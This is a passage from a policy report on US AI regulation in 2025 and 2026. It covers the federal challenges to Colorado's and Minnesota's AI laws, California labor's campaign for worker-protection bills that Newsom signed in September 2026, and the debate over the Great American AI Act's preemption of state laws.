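The government based its argument on equal protection, not the burden on interstate commerce. The Justice Department said the Colorado law required companies to guard against unintended differences in how their products affected people of different races and sexes, while exempting some discrimination meant to increase diversity. That argument would be hard to use against SB 947, which was about human oversight, but it could more plausibly be used against California's civil rights regulations on automated hiring.

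Colorado repealed its AI act on May 14, before any court had decided the case, and replaced it with a law that takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to LawFuel's *Colorado’s AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado’s AI Act* (2026). The administration was not solely responsible for the repeal, since efforts to amend and delay the act were under way before it joined the lawsuit. *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026) reported that a July federal proposal against state AI laws still cited the repealed act. The lawsuit also continued. In early October, *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026) reported that enforcement remained suspended while the state's attorney general prepared rules for the replacement.

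Cooper, Weaver and colleagues, in *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*, expected the government's move to encourage challenges elsewhere. In July xAI sued Minnesota over its ban on "nudification" technology, which makes realistic nude images of people from ordinary pictures. The Justice Department filed in support of xAI in August, according to Constantin's *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban* (2026).

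This time, a federal judge refused to block the ban. xAI appealed the September 4 ruling. The judge found that the balance of interests weighed "heavily in favor of the state", according to Law360's *Musk's XAI Can't Block Minn. Ban On Image 'Nudification'*. But AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* explained that the ruling depended mainly on timing, because xAI had waited almost three months after the law passed to sue and had not shown irreparable harm. A company that sued promptly might do better.

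*Trump tried to block state AI regulations, but some states are forging ahead* (Levy, 2026) found that six months after the order, states were increasingly regulating AI, including how employers use it. Their bills were narrower than before, but Levy traced this to governors who had vetoed or derailed broader ones as too hard on the industry. The change from SB 7 to SB 947 fits that pattern. Since October 2026, Connecticut employers have had to disclose whether AI played a part in a mass layoff. That rule is close to labor's aims, though nothing connects it to the AFL-CIO's task force.

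### Newsom and other Californians respond

California had passed 42 AI laws in a decade, more than any other state, according to KQED's *Trump’s AI Order Provokes Pushback from California Officials and Consumer Advocates* (2025). In The Markup's *State AI regulation is in the crosshairs of Trump executive order* (2025), a CalMatters reporter described California as the state hardest hit by the order.

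Governor Newsom attacked the order the day Trump signed it. In a statement from his office, *Trump’s AI executive order advances corruption, not innovation*, he accused Trump and David Sacks, the president's AI adviser, of "running a con". The statement defended state laws on child safety, sexual deepfakes, robocall scams and the risk of AI catastrophes. Of the laws it cited, the one protecting performers' digital likenesses came closest to the federation's concerns. The statement also praised California's partnerships with Google, Microsoft and other technology companies, and boasted that the state attracted more AI investment than its rivals.

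Attorney General Rob Bonta was more cautious, telling reporters that the order raised "great concerns" but that his office would not sue until there was an action it could challenge. Bauer-Kahan called the order a dangerous attack on the states' constitutional authority and listed employment discrimination among the harms states needed to address. State Senator Josh Becker wondered what would happen to a companion chatbot law he had co-written, since only part of it dealt with children.

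The labor-aligned Economic Policy Institute's *Executive Order to challenge or deter state laws* described the order as an attempt to force states to drop regulations. There is no known statement from the California Labor Federation about the order. The closest is from two months earlier, when Gonzalez promised in the AFL-CIO's October release to stand up to technology companies "pushing a dangerous deregulatory agenda". Her next major public appearance on AI was aimed at Newsom.

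### The February 2026 press conference

On February 4, 2026, after an AI summit the federation organized, Gonzalez held a press conference near the state Capitol with Shuler and the leaders of four other state federations. AFL-CIO's *Labor Leaders Call on State Governments to Protect Workers from AI* listed them as Charlie Wishman of Iowa, Susie Martinez of Nevada, Yvonne Brooks of Georgia and Braxton Winston II of North Carolina. Several of their states voted early in presidential primaries or wanted to, and many expected Newsom to run in 2028.

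Gonzalez announced that the federation would sponsor or support about two dozen bills that year on AI's effects on workers, and asked Newsom to back them. Besides SB 947, they included requirements that employers give notice before replacing jobs with AI, and another attempt to restrict workplace surveillance.

She said union members would not have "a lot of motivation to walk precincts" for a candidate who ignored the technology that was taking their jobs. She also warned that Newsom could not wait out his last year in office and expect to avoid questions about AI and the industry's billionaires, according to a news report on Sen. McNerney's website, *Labor unions urge Gov. Gavin Newsom, California lawmakers*. Wishman said Iowans would ask about Newsom's record before their caucuses, and told him that he could "actually help the rest of the nation on this".

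The visitors gave the federation leverage it lacked on its own. Newsom could not run for governor again, so he no longer had much need for California unions' help in a state election, but support from unions in other states might matter to him. The event also served the task force's purpose, because a California law would give the other federations an example to take to their own legislatures. One speaker described a "golden moment before it's too late to pass AI laws at the state level". However, the AFL-CIO's release on the event did not mention Trump's order and named Newsom as the official who had vetoed the previous year's bill.

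Newsom's spokesperson, Tara Gallegos, replied that no governor had done more to regulate AI in a way that protected workers "without killing jobs or innovation". Concern about jobs and innovation explains much of his distance from the federation. California faced a projected $18 billion deficit and increasingly relied on tax revenue from AI. Julie Salley, a consultant to the Assembly's privacy committee, had told students the day before that she would not want to be the governor who caused a recession, especially if she might run for federal office.

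Industry spending added to this pressure. Meta spent $4.6 million on lobbying California officials in 2025, its highest total yet, and put $65 million into political action committees for pro-AI candidates in the week of the press conference. Newsom could oppose Trump's order with little risk of angering either side of his party, since it threatened laws he had signed, but labor's bills forced him to choose between unions and employers.

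His national ambitions did not settle that choice. Axios' *Unions prepare for battle over AI in 2028 elections* (2026) reported that Democratic candidates would struggle to satisfy both the party's business-friendly wing and a progressive base increasingly hostile to AI. The AFL-CIO invited none of the possible candidates to its convention that June, to avoid making the event too political, but union leaders there, including Lynch, criticized the candidates' AI policies.

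## The three-year preemption bill and California's new laws, June to December 2026

On June 4, 2026, Jay Obernolte, the California Republican who had defended the moratorium in committee, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a narrower preemption proposal called the Great American AI Act. For three years, it would stop states from regulating how companies develop AI models, but states could still regulate how people use them. The two published the 269-page discussion draft for comment before introducing a bill. Two more Republicans and two more Democrats backed it, including Scott Peters of California, according to the Office of Representative Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act* (2026).

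### What the draft would ban, and what it offered in return

In one sentence, *The Great American AI Act Discussion Draft* (2026), posted by the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, would forbid states to "establish, continue in effect, or enforce" any law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. Development means what a company does to a model before making it available for use. That includes choosing what to train it for, training it, adjusting an existing model through further training, and testing whether it is safe enough to release. The ban would lapse after three years unless Congress renewed it.

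States would keep their general laws, their common-law remedies, and any law on what happens once a model is available, including the "use of any artificial intelligence system, product, or service".

*Frontier AI Goes Federal*, by the data policy think tank Future of Privacy Forum, called the draft far narrower than the 2025 House moratorium, which also covered automated decision systems. The draft went further in one respect, because it would stop states from passing the laws it covered, while the moratorium only blocked enforcement.

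In return, the largest AI developers would take on federal safety duties. According to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*, companies with more than $500 million in revenue would have to publish and follow plans for preventing catastrophic risks. They would have to report serious safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives were in imminent danger, and hire federally licensed auditors to examine them twice a year. Fines could reach $1 million a day. Employees who reported violations of federal AI law would gain protection from retaliation, including double back pay if they were fired for it.

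State attorneys general could help enforce the safety rules, but a federal lawsuit would pause a state's suit over the same violations. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) pointed out that the safety and audit rules would expire after three years. The industry's new duties would therefore last no longer than the ban on state laws.

The draft offered most workers only information. Federal law already requires many employers to give 60 days' notice of a mass layoff. The draft would have required employers to say in that notice whether AI was a "substantial factor", estimate the share of job losses AI caused, and describe any retraining they had offered. The Labor Department would have forecast employment in at least 15 occupations sensitive to AI and studied ways to help displaced workers. The draft placed no limits on employers' use of AI to discipline, dismiss or monitor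 staff.

### Whether the line would hold

*Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), from the office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, a sponsor of the bill, lists "labor and workplace protections" among the general laws that states would keep. The laws that states would lose concern AI companies. California would lose its requirement that developers publish summaries of their training data, and part of its law on marking AI-generated images, audio and video. Federal rules would replace SB 53, the California safety law that Newsom signed in 2025, and similar laws in New York and Illinois.

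This division answers Kevin Frazier's objection that one state's rules on training models end up governing the whole country, and it leaves employment law to the states.

The sponsors' answer does not cover a California law about automated firing, which is not a general law because it singles out AI. Such a law would have to qualify under the separate exception for laws on deployment and use, and critics focused their attack on that exception.

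Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a group that campaigns for AI safeguards, argued in *How the Great American AI Act Harms Workers, Children, and Civil Rights* that worker protections inevitably extend to how AI is developed. An employer usually buys a finished product and has no access to the training data or the model's internal settings. If the software holds down wages or selects the wrong people for dismissal, only the developer can correct it, and the developer's records may hold the only evidence of what went wrong. ARI thought a state that could regulate only employers could do little except forbid them to use AI, which it called "a blunt, unlikely intervention".

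ARI overlooked a compromise that the California Labor Federation had been pursuing for two years. A state can let an employer use the software but require a person to check the result, and the employer can comply without anyone retraining the model. ARI's argument is stronger for discrimination in hiring. A manager who reviews applicants one at a time may never notice that the software gives older people lower scores, and the bill would forbid a state from requiring the developer to test for this before release.

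*Opposition to the Great American AI Act* (2026), a letter to congressional leaders from the advocacy group Demand Progress, predicted that companies would describe almost any state AI law as a rule about development. The signatories cited AB 1064, a California bill to keep companies from deploying chatbots that posed certain risks to children. Its critics had claimed that it would force companies to change how they trained and evaluated their models. The signatories argued that a state attorney general with a small budget, faced with such a claim, might decide against bringing a case even if the preemption argument would fail in court.

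That fear is reasonable for laws near the boundary. FPF, which took no side, noted that many state laws do not neatly separate development from deployment, and that some require risk assessments before the release of systems that employers will later use. A law Newsom signed in September 2026 raises the same problem because it requires chatbot operators to assess risks before launch. Under the draft, testing a model before release counts as development if the company trained the model itself, but perhaps not if it built its chatbot on another company's model.

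### Labor's response

The AFL-CIO and the American Civil Liberties Union came out against the draft's preemption of state laws within days, according to Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026). Randi Weingarten of the American Federation of Teachers and Sara Nelson of the flight attendants' union then issued a joint statement that they described as echoing the AFL-CIO's. In AFT's *Union Leaders Urge Congress to Reject the Great American AI Act*, they answered "Hard no" and called the draft a giveaway to the AI industry "at the expense of American workers". They also said it would block responsible state laws, but didn't name any.

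On June 18, more than 130 groups sent the letter Demand Progress had organized. National signatories included the Service Employees International Union (SEIU), the public employees' union AFSCME, the teachers and the Communications Workers of America. Several California labor organizations also signed, including the San Francisco Labor Council, SEIU Local 1021 and the Writers Guild of America West.

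The California Labor Federation did not sign, and it is unclear whether the federation took any public position on the draft. The national AFL-CIO did not sign either, although it had already declared its opposition.

The letter's signatories granted that parts of the draft were worthwhile, including workforce training and greater openness from the largest developers, but said Congress could pass those without preemption. They went too far in denying that the ban was narrower than earlier ones, since the earlier moratorium would plainly have covered SB 7 and the new wording would not. Most of their examples came from outside the workplace, such as self-driving cars, copied voices and chatbots that had harmed children, though they did mention biased hiring software.

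These unions were open to federal law on AI. Earlier that spring, the Economic Policy Institute, the AFL-CIO Tech Institute and two other groups had led a letter asking Congress to legislate on AI at work. The AFL-CIO, SEIU, the United Food and Commercial Workers and the California School Employees Association signed it, but the California federation was not listed among the signatories. In the Economic Policy Institute's *More than 40 organizations call on Congress to center workers* (2026), the signatories said that some states were doing nothing, so Congress had to provide "a baseline of protection for people across the country". They wanted the federal law to set a floor so that states could respond as the technology changed.

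The draft met neither part of that standard. It set no federal minimum for how employers use AI, and it capped what states could require of developers. Its three-year limit partly addressed the signatories' worry that a rigid federal law would soon be out of date.

### What Newsom signed

On September 30, 2026, while the draft was still pending in Washington, Newsom signed four AI bills that the federation had sponsored. It was his last day to sign or veto bills before leaving office in January. The Teamsters co-sponsored all of them except SB 951. The table compares each law with what labor had sought before. It draws on summaries by the California Federation of Labor Unions (2026) and on ABC News' *California Gov. Gavin Newsom signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026), an Associated Press report.

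| Law | What it does | What labor had sought earlier |
|---|---|---|
| SB 947 | Bars employers from using AI to discipline or fire workers without human oversight and corroborating data | SB 7 also required notice to workers about the software |
| SB 951 | Gives workers more information when AI causes mass layoffs; orders a state study of AI's effect on hiring and the workforce | Notice before an employer replaces jobs with AI |
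| AB 1331 | Bans AI surveillance in workplace bathrooms | The 2025 version covered off-duty areas generally, including break areas |
| AB 1883 | Bars employers from using AI surveillance to infer workers' emotions or collect data from their brains and nerves | AB 1221 also covered facial and gait recognition and required employers to disclose their monitoring tools |

The surveillance measures shrank the most. A rule about bathrooms does little for a warehouse worker whom software tracks by face or gait. SB 947 kept more of its original purpose, since employers must now involve a person and have some independent evidence before acting on software's recommendations.

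Judgments of the outcome differed even within one newsroom. Lost Coast Outpost ran the CalMatters report on the signings as *On AI, Newsom Gives Labor Only Some of What It Demanded* (2026), but CalMatters later changed its own headline to *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded* (Johnson, 2026). Four is a modest number compared with the two dozen or so AI bills that Gonzalez promised in February to sponsor or support. But Newsom also signed bills from other unions, including one that keeps licensed professionals in charge of clinical decisions and another that prohibits California State University from replacing faculty with AI.

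Newsom, who had vetoed SB 7 a year earlier as too broad, criticized Trump for failing to pass comprehensive AI rules. The day before, Trump had announced that technology leaders had signed a voluntary accord to police themselves. According to ABC News, Newsom said California had to do much more because Washington was not leading, and he left open the possibility of calling legislators back for a special session on AI.

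The federation presented the laws as an example for the rest of the country. Gonzalez said Newsom had "shown the country how we can begin to put guardrails on AI at work", and that other states could now see what happens when workers lead. Chrissy Lynch, her co-chair on the AFL-CIO task force, said it was time for Massachusetts to act. Shuler was more measured, calling the bills "an essential step forward" that had passed despite heavy corporate lobbying, and saying there was still a long way to go in California and nationwide. None of the three mentioned preemption in these remarks, though Lynch said California had shown that "states can act now".

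The federation also called all four laws the first of their kind in the nation. That claim needs some qualification for SB 951, because Connecticut had already passed a law requiring employers to disclose whether mass layoffs were related to AI. Employers there report this to the state's Labor Department, while under California's law workers receive the information.

### SB 947 under the three federal proposals

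SB 947 does what the federation had wanted from the start, so it is a good test of how much the federal threat had changed. If a California warehouse uses software that scores its workers and recommends dismissing one of them, SB 947 requires human oversight and other data to support the decision.

The House moratorium of 2025 would have made SB 947's rule unenforceable until 2035. Like SB 7, SB 947 restricts the use of an automated decision system, and the moratorium's main exception would not have covered it. Under the later Senate versions, California could have kept enforcing the rule by turning down federal money.

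SB 947 would survive the December 2025 executive order unless the Justice Department sued and won. Neither the equal protection argument from the Colorado case nor a compelled speech claim fits it well. Federal agencies could still try to pressure California through grants. SB 951 looks more vulnerable because it requires employers to make a disclosure, but the administration would be attacking a kind of disclosure that Obernolte and Trahan proposed to write into federal law.

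The law would also survive the Great American AI Act, and more securely. The warehouse is using a product that a developer has already released, and the draft expressly lets states regulate such use. The company can obey SB 947 without changing the model. The case would be harder if the warehouse trained the software further on its own personnel files, because the draft would then treat the company as a developer. Even then, the company would have a weak argument for preemption, because California would be regulating the dismissal, which comes after the training.

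The draft would have limited the state laws the federation could seek next. If human reviewers turned out to approve whatever the software recommended, California might want to require vendors to test dismissal software for errors before selling it. The draft would have barred the state from passing such a law for three years, because it would regulate how vendors train and test their models. The unions' opposition makes more sense as a defense of future bills like that one than of SB 947.

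### Congress after the midterms

The draft met resistance in both parties almost immediately. The House Democrats' commission on AI rejected it as a basis for negotiation the day it was released. Two of the commission's three leaders, Ted Lieu of California and Valerie Foushee of North Carolina, had written bills that the draft incorporated, so they objected to the package as a whole but not to everything in it. Lieu told Roll Call that he shared Trahan's sense of urgency but that "you have to build a consensus".

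Among Republicans, Majority Leader Steve Scalise supported preemption but said he would look to the House Energy and Commerce Committee and its chairman, Brett Guthrie, for a bill. Chip Roy of Texas called federal preemption a "non-starter", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). The technology lobby group NetChoice complained that the audits could expose companies' trade secrets, though its industry had long wanted relief from state laws.

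News From The States reported in *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026) that by late September the only AI measure Congress could plausibly pass before the elections was a weak one on electricity costs. The draft preemption bill had not become law when voters gave Democrats control of both chambers, starting in January 2027.

That changes who will write the next federal proposal. Lieu had promised that by the end of 2026 his commission would give Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, a framework for a Democratic majority. In its letter, the Economic Policy Institute had urged the commission to put workers first and asked for a federal law that would let states set stricter rules. If the commission follows that advice, a law like SB 947 would remain in force even if Congress set a weaker national rule. Democrats are divided on this, however. Trahan, Peters and Suhas Subramanyam of Virginia had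 put their names to a draft that included a ceiling on state rules.

Any bill also needs Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) saw this as an opportunity for lighter regulation, since members who wanted strict rules would have to bargain with an administration that did not. Such a bargain is risky for the federation because preemption is the concession the White House has sought most persistently. A stalemate would leave the states free to legislate. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expected the patchwork of state laws to outlast the midterms, but thought the new Congress could still produce a federal standard.
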